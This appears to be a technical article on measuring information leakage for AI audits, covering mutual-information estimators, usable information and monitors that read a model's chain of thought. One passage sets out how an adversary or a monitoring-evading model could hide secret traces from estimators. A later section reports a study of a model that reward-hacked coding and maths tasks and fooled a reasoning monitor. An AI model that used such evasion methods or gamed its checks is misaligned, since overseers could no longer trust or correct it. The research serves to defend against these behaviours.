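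A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For the test to raise an alarm in 80% of audits (a *power* of 80%), the true rate must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from 50%. The standard error is 0.5/√N, so setting 2.80 × 0.5/√N equal to 0.059 gives about 570 runs. The 0.1% level, which suits an auditor who tests many features at once, replaces 1.96 with 3.29 and requires about 1,230 runs.

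The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the mutual information, so detecting 0.001 bits takes about 5,700 samples at the 5% level. It also grows with the size of the table. A G-test on a 16 × 16 table needs about 4,200 samples to detect 0.01 bits with 80% power, because it tests for every kind of deviation and each kind adds noise.

Measuring a dependence takes many more samples than detecting one. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* (Bhattacharyya, Price and colleagues, 2020) shows that for small tables, distinguishing zero mutual information from at least ε takes on the order of 1/ε samples, while estimating it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε². Near independence, mutual information grows with the square of the match rate's deviation from chance, so a tiny amount of information corresponds to a fairly visible deviation. Around a match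 rate of 75%, changes in mutual information are proportional to changes in the match rate, and an error of 0.01 in the rate shifts the estimate by about 0.016 bits.

For the model whose word matches the secret bit 75% of the time, estimating the 0.19 bits to within 0.01 bits at 95% confidence takes about 18,000 runs, using the usual normal approximation. Intervals guaranteed to hold for any distribution over the table are wider. When Stefani and colleagues repeated their 100,000-sample simulation of a noisy channel many times, 95% of the estimates fell within a range 0.012 bits wide, about a third of the width of their refined guaranteed interval.

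The power calculation also assumes that both variables are well balanced. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a flag, and the output always reveals it. The flag and the output share 0.011 bits, slightly more than in the example above, but there is a 57% chance that none of 570 runs contains the flag. An auditor who plants the secret can avoid this by making the flag appear in half the runs. If the output feature is rare, balancing the secret helps less, and the auditor should redo the calculation with the rates expected in the audit.

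### When the alphabets grow

Larger alphabets make estimation harder mainly by increasing bias. Paninski proves that if the sample grows only in proportion to the number of possible values, the bias of the plug-in, Miller–Madow and jackknife estimates of entropy need not vanish. The variance does shrink, so repeated audits would give nearly the same wrong estimate. Standard confidence intervals account for the variance but not the bias, and he warns that they drastically understate the error.

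Later *minimax* results, which concern the best possible performance on the worst possible distribution, established how much a better estimator can help. Wu and Yang show that estimating the entropy of a variable with k values requires on the order of k/log k samples, whereas the plug-in estimate needs on the order of k. *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) describes an estimator that achieves the same rate by treating common and rare values differently. For common values, it uses the plug-in formula with a correction. For rare ones, it replaces −p ln p with a close polynomial approximation, because samples allow an unbiased estimate of a polynomial. Miller–Madow, the jackknife and Dirichlet smoothing do not achieve this rate.

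*Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) proves that, for mutual information between two variables with S values each, the best estimators need on the order of S²/ln S samples, while the plug-in estimate needs on the order of S². When S is 256, these formulas give roughly 12,000 and 66,000 samples, before multiplying by constants that the theory doesn't specify.

They also tested the practical gain on seven variables with 200 values each, six of which depended directly on the seventh. The task was to use estimates of mutual information to work out which variables were linked. The method found every link soon after the sample passed 5,000 when it used the improved estimator, but with plug-in estimates it did as badly as possible until the sample reached about 25,000.

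Testing for dependence scales better. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) gives the smallest number of samples needed to distinguish independent variables from ones whose joint distribution is at least ε from independence in total variation. For two variables with S values each, this is on the order of S/ε². With 256 values each and a distance of 0.25, the same distance as for the secret bit and the word, that is about 4,000 samples, again up to a constant.

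An auditor with fewer samples can group the values into a small number of classes. By the data-processing inequality, the classes share no more information than the original values, so if the classes are dependent, the original values are too. Paninski requires that the grouping not depend on the data, and recommends finer groups as the sample grows. But grouping can hide a leak. If a model signals a secret by choosing between two synonyms and the auditor puts both in the same class, the signal will not appear in the table at any sample size.

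## Neural estimators for activations and text

A model's activations at one layer are typically a list of several thousand continuous numbers, and different prompts almost never produce the same list. An auditor therefore can't count how often each list occurs with each secret. Grouping the lists into a few classes would make counting possible, but the auditor would need to know in advance which differences between activations matter. Neural estimators learn those differences from the data. They can succeed in hundreds of dimensions when the dependence between activations and secret is simple, but they can also return a badly wrong number that looks plausible.

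### Why counting and nearest neighbours fail

If an auditor sorts each of 500 activations into a "high" or "low" bin, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible combinations, so a realistic sample would almost never contain the same one twice. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) give the general rule that an accurate estimate of mutual information takes far more than (A/a)^K samples, where A is the range of each coordinate, a is the size of the distribution's finest details, and K is the total number of dimensions of both variables. They note that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

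Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid bins by using distances between samples. For each sample, their *KSG estimator* finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, where a neighbour must be close in both X and Y. It then counts the samples within that distance in X alone, n_x, and in Y alone, n_y. If the variables depend on each other, samples that are close in X tend to be close in Y too, so these counts stay small. The estimate in nats is

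ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The distance treats all coordinates alike, so many irrelevant ones can obscure the few that matter. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, tested KSG with 10,000 samples on data in which only two coordinates of X had a correlated counterpart in Y. When X and Y had 5 dimensions each, the estimate was about 70% of the true value, and with 25 each it was 10%. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested KSG on 500-dimensional data with 4 bits of mutual information and got estimates between 1 and 2.8 bits.

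### How a critic scores pairs

Researchers call the network that scores true and shuffled pairs the *critic*. Its ideal score for a pair is the logarithm of how many times more often that pair occurs among true pairs than among shuffled ones. The average of this ideal score over true pairs is the mutual information.

For the secret bit and the word "begin" or "start", each matching combination has probability 0.375 among true pairs and 0.25 among shuffled ones, so its ideal score is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585. Each mismatched combination has probability 0.125 among true pairs and 0.25 among shuffled ones, so its ideal score is −1. Three quarters of true pairs match, so the average score over true pairs is 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.19 bits, as before.

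*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) explains that neural estimators have an advantage in high dimensions because the critic learns one score instead of a density over all the coordinates. The critic can also learn to ignore irrelevant coordinates. When Czyż and colleagues added irrelevant dimensions, neural estimates stayed stable while KSG's collapsed.

The main neural estimators differ in how they convert scores into nats. **MINE** uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which subtracts the logarithm of the shuffled pairs' average exponentiated score. With an ideal critic, that average should be exactly 1, but Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that its variance over n shuffled pairs is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in nats. For 128 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.34 if the variables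 share 4 bits, 2.8 if they share 10, and about 90 if they share 20. Even a perfectly trained MINE can therefore give very different answers on different samples.

**InfoNCE** turns the problem into a matching test. For each x in a batch of n pairs, the critic scores all n values of y, only one of which is the true partner. The estimate is the average over the batch of

ln [ e^score(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ e^score(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ]

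The numerator is one of the n terms in the sum, so the fraction cannot exceed n and the estimate cannot exceed ln n. With a batch of 128 pairs, the estimate can be at most 7 bits, however many batches the auditor collects. An estimate of 20 bits requires a batch of about a million pairs, and therefore about 10¹² scores. However, the estimate varies little, and its average on fresh data never exceeds the true value.

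**SMILE**, which Song and Ermon proposed to reduce MINE's variance, clips each exponential for a shuffled pair to between e^−τ and e^τ. The result is no longer a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose that the output always reveals a secret drawn from 1,024 equally likely codewords. An ideal critic scores true pairs at ln 1,024, or 6.93, and mismatched pairs at minus infinity. One shuffled pair in 1,024 matches by chance. With τ = 5, clipping changes the average exponential from 1 to 0.152, and the estimate becomes 6.93 − ln 0.152 = 8.82 nats, or 12.7 bits, although the secret has only 10 bits of entropy. Only an auditor who knew the secret's entropy, for example from having planted it, would notice that the estimate is impossible.

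### Early stress tests

Nobody knows the true mutual information for real data, so Song and Ermon checked whether estimators satisfy its basic properties. The estimate should be zero for independent variables. Processing a variable should not raise the estimate. The estimate should double when two independent copies of the same pair of variables are combined.

The tests used images as X and the top rows of the same images as Y. Most estimators correctly gave zero when Y contained no rows. MINE failed the processing test on handwritten digits. InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE all failed the doubling test because, once Y contained many rows, they gave about the same figure for two images as for one. An estimator that modelled the distributions directly passed the doubling test but failed the others, so no method passed all three. Failing the doubling test matters in an audit because a model that leaks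 two independent secrets could appear to leak no more than a model that leaks one. *MIST* (2025), an estimator that learned its behaviour through training, still failed the processing and doubling tests.

Czyż and colleagues instead built 40 tasks in which the true mutual information is known. They started from distributions whose mutual information has a formula, then stretched, bent or twisted each variable in reversible ways. These transformations do not change the true value, but they did change the estimates. On three-dimensional Gaussian data, neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats. After a spiral transformation, which rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, they became inaccurate at 2 nats. The team concluded that the usual Gaussian tests had made estimators look better than they are. Nearly every method failed on distributions with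 long tails, in which extreme values are fairly common.

### Four bits in 500 dimensions

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested whether the number of dimensions in the data matters less than the number of *latent dimensions*, the ones that carry the dependence. They generated ten pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers that shared 4 bits in total. One fixed random network turned the ten X values into 500 numbers, and another did the same for Y. The critic received only the 500-dimensional data. It compressed each side to a short list of numbers, an *embedding*, and used the dot product of the two embeddings as its score.

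Using InfoNCE and the procedure described below, they recovered 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples. With 16,384 samples, they got 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, which is further from the true value and three error bars below it. Other recent methods did much worse on the same data. Two versions of MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models, gave 131 and 412 bits from the larger sample.

The team then spread the same 4 bits over more latent dimensions:

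| Latent dimensions | Information in each | Correlation in each | (Latent dimensions)² / bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 bits | 0.65 | 25 | About 4 bits from 256 samples |
| 100 | 0.04 bits | 0.23 | 2,500 | Only part of the 4 bits from about 100,000 samples |
| 500 | 0.008 bits | 0.11 | 62,500 | Far below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples |

The fourth column comes from their scaling rule, which requires at least on the order of K²/I samples, where K is the number of latent dimensions and I is the total information. K is squared because extra dimensions add noise and also leave less information in each one. The rule gives the number of samples at which an estimate first rises above zero, and an accurate estimate takes more. They derived the rule for Gaussian variables with linear relationships, and have only experimental evidence that it roughly holds for more complicated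 ones.

The amount of shared information also affects accuracy. When the ten latent dimensions shared 8 bits instead of 4, InfoNCE's estimates levelled off near 7 bits, the maximum possible with batches of 128 pairs, and SMILE's overestimate grew with the sample size. A modified SMILE stayed accurate from about 100 samples upwards. It adds noise to the embeddings and penalises those far from a standard Gaussian, which makes it harder for the critic to memorise individual samples. The team reports good results with it up to about 10 bits.

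### A procedure that can report failure

Neural estimators normally return a number whether or not they have worked. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore propose a protocol that includes a way to fail:

1. Start with InfoNCE. If the estimate approaches the logarithm of the batch size, use larger batches or the modified SMILE.
2. During training, track the estimate on held-out pairs. It rises at first, then falls as the critic begins to memorise the training pairs. Choose the moment when it peaks, and record the estimate on the *training* pairs at that moment.
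3. Repeat with longer embeddings until the estimate stops rising.
4. Split the data into γ equal parts, for every γ from 1 to 10. Estimate the information separately in each part and average the results for each γ.
5. Plot the averages against γ, fit a straight line and extend it to γ = 0, which represents an infinite sample. If the bias is inversely proportional to the sample size, as for the plug-in estimate, it grows in proportion to γ and this step removes it.
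6. Check the plot for curvature by fitting a quadratic. If the quadratic coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, drop the largest γ and try again. If the range shrinks to γ ≤ 5, report that no reliable estimate is possible.

They tried the protocol on pairs of 784-pixel images of the same handwritten digit. One image was randomly rotated and resized, and the other was a different example of the digit with a noisy background. The two images shared only the digit's identity, which carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The protocol estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. A kink in the plot suggested that samples smaller than about 4,000 would make the estimates too low.

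The curvature check detects some errors due to sample size, but it can miss a critic that is too weak. On one of Czyż and colleagues' spiral tasks, where each variable has three dimensions, the protocol gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats against a true value of 1.02, and the plot passed the check. Increasing the critic from 16 to 256 units per layer raised the estimate to 0.99 ± 0.05 nats. Six of the 40 tasks failed the check even though their estimates were within 0.04 nats of the true value.

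The check can also miss a sample that is too small. When the team applied the protocol to another estimator, f-DIME, with 256 samples of the 4-bit data, the plot passed and the estimate was 1.14 ± 0.15 bits. They then added a check for points that fall systematically on one side of the line. An auditor would not know the true value, so a narrow error bar could easily mislead them.

This protocol's estimate is also not a lower bound, because it is computed on pairs that the critic trained on. The team chose the training estimate because the held-out estimate was consistently too low in their tests. Their argument for this choice assumes that the critic is already close to ideal. An auditor who wants a cautious estimate can instead freeze the critic and compute InfoNCE on a third set of pairs that was not used for training or for deciding when to stop. After allowing for sampling error, the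 result is a valid lower bound, though it still cannot exceed the batch-size ceiling.

### Benchmarks on text embeddings

Researchers convert text into vectors with a language model before applying these estimators. Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, used film reviews and BERT, an early language model, to build test data with known mutual information. They paired different reviews with the same sentiment, positive or negative, so that each pair shared 1 bit. They joined the vectors of several reviews to get larger amounts of shared information, and randomly flipped the sentiment on one side to get fractional amounts.

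No estimator was best across Gaussian data, images and text. When the estimators had to find 16 independent bits, some remained accurate on text and images, but all became inaccurate on Gaussian data. Increasing the vector length to as many as 10,000 numbers did not reduce accuracy, which fits the finding that the number of latent dimensions affects accuracy more than the length of the data.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) used the same suite with 2 to 10 bits of mutual information and batches of 64. At that batch size, ordinary InfoNCE cannot give estimates above 6 bits. A corrected version, InfoNCE-anchor, tracked the true values most closely on all three kinds of data.

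These text results are encouraging, but the task was easy because Lee and Rhee had fine-tuned BERT on the sentiment labels, so a simple classifier could read the shared bit from the vectors almost perfectly. An embedding used to look for a secret code in ordinary text would not have been fine-tuned on that code. It might also give synonyms such as "begin" and "start" nearly identical vectors, which would hide a code much as putting them in the same class does.

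*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect from the choice of representation. When a trained network had compressed photographs to 512 numbers, MINE and InfoNCE estimated mutual information to within 0.05 nats of the true value. With 16 numbers, even KSG was within 0.01 nats. Neural estimators failed completely on the raw pixels, although by the data-processing inequality the pixels carry at least as much information as any compressed version. Each family of methods beat the others on some of the paper's tests, but none worked on all of them.

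Similarly, Lee and Rhee found that estimates inside an image network were accurate for its upper layers but could be badly wrong for its lower ones. An estimate may rise from layer to layer only because the information becomes easier for the critic to detect.

An auditor may also want to know how much a text adds to what is already known, such as the prompt. *When Does Text Inform?* addresses a similar problem, in which text accompanies a series of numbers. It estimates the information in the text and numbers together, then subtracts the estimate for the numbers alone. KSG's bias differs between the two estimates, so the result can violate the laws of information. Using the same critic architecture for both estimates avoids this mismatch, but their remaining errors may not cancel.

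### Which secrets leave low-dimensional traces

The important quantity in an audit of activations is the latent dimension, which is how many numbers it takes to summarise what the activations reveal about the secret. Suppose a secret bit shifts 4,096 activations slightly, always in the same pattern. One weighted sum of the activations then captures the whole trace, so the latent dimension is 1. An estimator may find the trace with a few hundred runs if the shift in that sum is large compared with its ordinary variation. A secret with a handful of possible values, such as which of ten topics the model is concealing, resembles the digit experiment and might take several thousand runs.

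Facts that the model uses are good candidates for such simple traces, because its later layers have to extract them too. The model may even have already extracted most of the structure that the estimator would otherwise have to learn. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that estimates for photographs with 3,072 values each settled quickly when a pretrained image network compressed the photographs, but were still rising at about 100,000 samples when everything was trained from scratch.

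A long secret can be easy to detect but hard to measure. If a model stores each bit of a 128-bit key along its own direction, the scaling rule gives 128²/128 = 128, so detection might take only hundreds of runs. But an InfoNCE estimate of 128 bits would require a batch of 2¹²⁸ pairs. An auditor who planted the key would do better to decode it in blocks and apply Fano's inequality, as described earlier.

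An adversary, such as a developer who trains a model to hide something or a model that has learned to evade monitoring, can make the trace harder to detect without using encryption. Under the scaling rule, spreading 4 bits over 1,000 latent dimensions instead of ten raises the minimum sample size from the order of 25 to the order of 250,000. The adversary could also make the direction that carries a secret bit depend on the prompt, so that no single weighted sum recovers the bit across all runs. Or it could apply a reversible distortion, like the spiral, that keeps all the information but makes it harder for the critic to detect.

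Stronger assumptions reduce the number of samples an estimator needs but give the adversary another way to hide information. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, model each variable flexibly but describe the link between them with a mixture of simple Gaussian forms. They add components to the mixture only while this improves the fit on held-out data. The estimator could therefore miss a code that a small mixture approximates poorly. Similarly, an auditor who first compresses the activations, keeping only the directions with the most variation, could miss a secret that lies in another direction.

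The auditor can make some of these tricks harder. If the auditor repeats the same prompt with different planted secrets, the direction can't change with the prompt. To test for any dependence, the auditor can train a critic once, freeze it, and compare its average score on fresh true pairs with its averages on shuffled versions of those pairs. This keeps the permutation test's false-alarm rate without retraining the critic for each shuffle. Repeating the full protocol for 999 shuffles would take more than a day even at 100 seconds each, roughly the time Abdelaleem and colleagues needed to try every embedding length on the full set of digit images.

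Before treating a low estimate as reassuring, the auditor should also add artificial traces of known strength to real activations and check that the estimator detects them. These should include traces spread over many directions and traces that change with the prompt. If the estimator misses a 4-bit trace spread over 100 directions in this test, a result near zero in the audit is not evidence against secrets stored that way.

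## Information that exists but cannot be read

Even a perfect estimate of mutual information can mislead an auditor, because mutual information includes every dependence that a reader with unlimited computing power could exploit. Suppose a model encrypts a random 1,000-bit message under a random 128-bit key. Anyone with both the ciphertext and the key can work out the message, so a reader with only the ciphertext has at most 128 bits of uncertainty about the message. The mutual information between ciphertext and message is therefore at least 1,000 − 128 = 872 bits, but an overseer without the key can't feasibly use any of it.

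In public-key encryption such as RSA, the published key mathematically determines the private key, so the private key adds no uncertainty. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that the ciphertext therefore has exactly as much mutual information with anything an auditor might want to predict as the plain text does.

A string can also look more random than it is. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness (cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it). A million bits generated from a 128-bit seed have at most 128 bits of entropy, yet a reader with realistic computing power and no access to the seed can predict them no better than a million coin tosses. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Entropy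 to Epiplexity* that information depends on the observer's computing power, which Shannon's theory leaves out.

### Activations keep the whole prompt

A similar problem affects audits of activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied the use of trained probes to find grammatical information in a network's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each word. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same embeddings. The network computes the embeddings from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality they can't carry more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Under this assumption the embeddings also determine the sentence, so the two amounts of information are equal, whatever the network has learned about grammar.

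Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the assumption holds for nearly all models of the standard kind, decoder-only transformers. Such models are almost surely *injective*, meaning that different prompts produce different activations, even at the last token alone. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's parameters. The usual components of a transformer make this function *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it.
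2. Construct one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. This rules out the first possibility, so a randomly initialised model keeps them apart.
3. Show that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot squeeze a spread-out distribution of parameters onto the thin set. Training therefore preserves the separation.

They also compared all pairs of 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion in total, and found no two prompts with the same final activations in any model they tested. A developer could still force such a collision by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Rounding can also cause collisions, because the theorem applies to exact real numbers. Von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits (*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*). *Verbalizing Subliminal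 Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from activations to the model's output probabilities.

If an auditor places a 10-bit secret in the prompt, the activations at the end of the prompt carry all 10 bits, whether the model uses the secret, ignores it or hides it. The auditor therefore learns nothing about the model from an estimate of 10 bits, and a lower estimate means only that the estimator missed some of the information. This does not apply to secrets from the training data, which may not be in the prompt.

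Recovering the prompt is sometimes practical. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activations. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the activations at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last position alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as having a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

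In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, some estimates of information contradicted the theory. They compared BERT, whose embeddings reflect the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives a word the same embedding in every sentence. In theory, BERT's embeddings carry at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they determine which word it is. But trained probes estimated more information in BERT's embeddings in only five of eleven languages, and 0.13 bits less in Turkish. The probes had limited training data, so their estimates partly reflected how easy the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

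### Usable information

Xu and colleagues had just proposed such a definition. It starts from a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors that a reader is able to use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f assigns probabilities to the values of Y, either after seeing X or without seeing anything (∅). The family's uncertainty about Y is the lowest average loss that any of its members can achieve:

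H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

*Usable information*, or V-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The family must allow its members to ignore X. This guarantees that usable information is never negative and is zero when X and Y are independent. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Otherwise, the usable information X gives about Y can differ from what Y gives about X, which is why the formula has an arrow. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard.

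A single activation can show how much the choice of probe family matters. Suppose the activation is 0 whenever a secret bit is 1, and −1 or +1 with equal probability whenever the bit is 0. The activation determines the bit, so if both values of the bit are equally likely, the mutual information is 1 bit. As the activation increases, a linear probe's prediction can only rise, fall or stay constant. Because the bit is 0 at both −1 and +1, the best linear probe ignores the activation. The usable information is therefore zero for linear probes, but 1 bit for probes that can square the activation.

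Suppose the model's next layer computes the absolute value of this activation. A linear probe on that layer can read the bit, so the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same. Decryption has the same effect on a ciphertext. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information more usable.

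Information can also become harder to read as a network processes it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the *residual stream*, the activations that each layer adds to, could read almost every image attribute they tested, including the colours of objects that the question never mentioned. Probes on only the output scores for "yes" and "no" could read mainly what affected the answer, such as noise that the researchers had added to the image. Probes given more of the output scores could read more attributes. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that a successful probe shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it.

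The definition measures success by log loss, which is awkward for comparing language models, because their probabilities also reflect differences in style. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues therefore generalise the definition to any measure of success, such as accuracy on a task. In their example, a text in French may contain a lot of information but has no value to readers who know only English.

### What a sample guarantees

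Restricting the predictors makes estimation much easier. Xu and colleagues prove that if every log probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N samples misses the true usable information by at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R is the family's *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well its members can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee is loose for small samples. In the paper's linear example, where inputs and targets are scaled to a length of at most 1, usable information cannot exceed 0.5 nats, and the error is at most 0.35 nats for 10,000 samples and 0.035 nats for a million, at 95% confidence. A large number of activations can make mutual information hopeless to estimate, but that number does not appear in this formula.

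This guarantee avoids the logarithmic ceiling on lower bounds because usable information can be larger than mutual information. In the earlier example, a faulty generator produces 128-bit secrets from a 30-bit seed. Predictors that can't spot the pattern begin with 128 bits of uncertainty. If the output copies the secret, it removes all of that uncertainty, so the usable information is 128 bits even though the mutual information is at most 30. Usable information can exceed mutual information only if the family's best guess without X is worse than the true distribution of Y. When an auditor plants a secret chosen by tossing fair coins, the uniform guess matches the true distribution. If the family includes that guess, its usable information is a lower bound on the mutual information, so a positive result shows that the mutual information is positive too.

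The theorem also assumes that the auditor finds the best predictor in the family. Standard training finds it for linear probes but may not for neural networks, and a poorly trained network will make a readable secret look unreadable.

Even with this guarantee, a null result applies only to the chosen family. With enough samples, an auditor using linear probes on the three-valued activation above could correctly show that the usable information is very close to zero, but anyone who squared the activation could still recover the secret bit.

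The family of predictors should therefore match the intended reader. An auditor testing whether a particular overseer could notice something should use predictors about as capable as that overseer, but finding a message meant for a capable confederate requires the strongest predictors available. Strong predictors can mislead an auditor who wants to know what a model has worked out for itself, because the activations contain the whole prompt and a powerful probe may work out the answer on its own.

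### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Companies increasingly use one language model to monitor another's chain of thought, and the value of doing so depends on how much the monitor can read. As the first section explained, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues show that dependence between reasoning and answer is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to help a monitor. They also show that if the reasoning carries I nats of information about the monitored property, it raises even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). For a yes-or-no property, the gain cannot exceed 50 percentage points anyway, so the bound is informative only when the reasoning carries less than 0.125 nats (0.18 bits) about the property.

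Fano's inequality sets the minimum information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. If the prompt leaves a yes-or-no property completely uncertain, the reasoning must provide at least 0.12 bits about it for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90%, and 0.92 bits for 99%. A small estimate of this information, if accurate, can therefore rule out a highly reliable monitor. Even when the estimate is large, a monitor may be unreliable because it can't read the information.

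To analyse real monitors, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues break the task into two parts. The monitor predicts from the reasoning what the model will output, then judges whether such an output has the property. Each part has its own error, measured as an average KL divergence:

- The *information gap* is the divergence between the model's true distribution of outputs, given its reasoning, and the monitor's prediction of it. Reasoning in a private code would make this gap large.
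- The *elicitation error* is the divergence between the correct judgement of an output and the monitor's judgement. It is large if, for instance, a plausible excuse persuades the monitor that cheating code is legitimate.

If the information gap and the elicitation error add up to ε nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal monitor's. A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap, since it can predict its own outputs exactly, but it may still judge them badly, which is elicitation error. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, which have limited ability to encode their reasoning.

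Usable information also explains how a monitor can do better with the reasoning than with the answer. The property the monitor is looking for depends only on the prompt and the answer, so given the prompt, the reasoning can't contain more mutual information about it than the answer does. But a sentence that states a plan to hard-code the test results is much easier to understand than a hundred lines of code that do so. For a monitor of limited ability, the reasoning may therefore contain more usable information.

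### Sixteen attempts at each prompt

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues estimate the mutual information between reasoning and answer without training a critic. For each prompt, the model produces 16 *rollouts*, or complete attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. The estimate for rollout i, with reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ for the prompt x, is

ln p(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − ln [ (1/16) Σₖ p(oᵢ | zₖ, x) ]

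The first term uses the probability that the model gives its output after its own reasoning. The second uses the average probability of the same output after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average is then 0.097, and the estimate is ln(0.8/0.097), or 2.1 nats (3 bits). If the reasoning makes no difference, the estimate is zero. This is a form of InfoNCE with the model's own probabilities as the critic, so it cannot exceed ln 16, which is 2.8 nats (4 bits). When the estimate is used as a training reward, it is also divided by the length of the output, which probably explains why the figures below are so small.

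They tested it while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on tasks that allowed cheating. In the coding task, the model was rewarded for passing two visible tests, so it could cheat by writing code that worked only for those tests. A third, hidden test detected this cheating. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. A second copy of the same model acted as a monitor, reading the first model's reasoning and judging whether it was cheating. In some runs, the first model received an extra reward when the monitor judged it honest, and some of these runs also rewarded a high estimate of mutual information. For comparison, other runs rewarded only genuine solutions.

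| Task and rewards | Estimate (nats) | Cheating rate | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "honest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: task | 0.002 | 95.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Coding: task + monitor | 0.004 | 72.0% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Coding: task + monitor + information | 0.030 | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Coding: genuine solutions only | 0.015 | 7.0% | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| Maths: task | −0.116 | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
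| Maths: task + monitor | −0.160 | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Maths: task + monitor + information | 0.069 | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Maths: genuine solutions only | −0.011 | 2.6% | 90.2% | 97.4% |

The information reward greatly reduced cheating. Genuine solutions rose from 25% to 71% in coding and from 1.4% to 19% in maths, compared with the runs that rewarded only the task and the monitor's approval.

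The evidence that the information reward made the reasoning easier to monitor is weaker. The last column gives the accuracy of a monitor that always answers "honest", which is 100% minus the cheating rate. In coding, adding the information reward raised the real monitor's accuracy from 28.5% to 88.9%, but the always-"honest" monitor's accuracy rose by almost the same amount. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the model cheating less rather than the monitor catching more cheating. Better evidence comes from a separate model that rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer. In coding, its average rating rose from 1.7 to 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4.

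A low estimate did not imply low accuracy either. The coding run that rewarded only the task had the lowest estimate of the four and the most accurate monitor. This is consistent with the theory, which limits how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning. When a model cheats 96% of the time, a monitor can be right 96% of the time by always predicting cheating, without using the reasoning at all.

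The clearly negative averages in maths suggest a mismatch between how the model generated its outputs and how the formula scored them. If the outputs came from exactly the probabilities the formula uses, its average could not fall below zero, even after dividing by length. The negative figures are therefore safer to use for comparing runs than as amounts of information.

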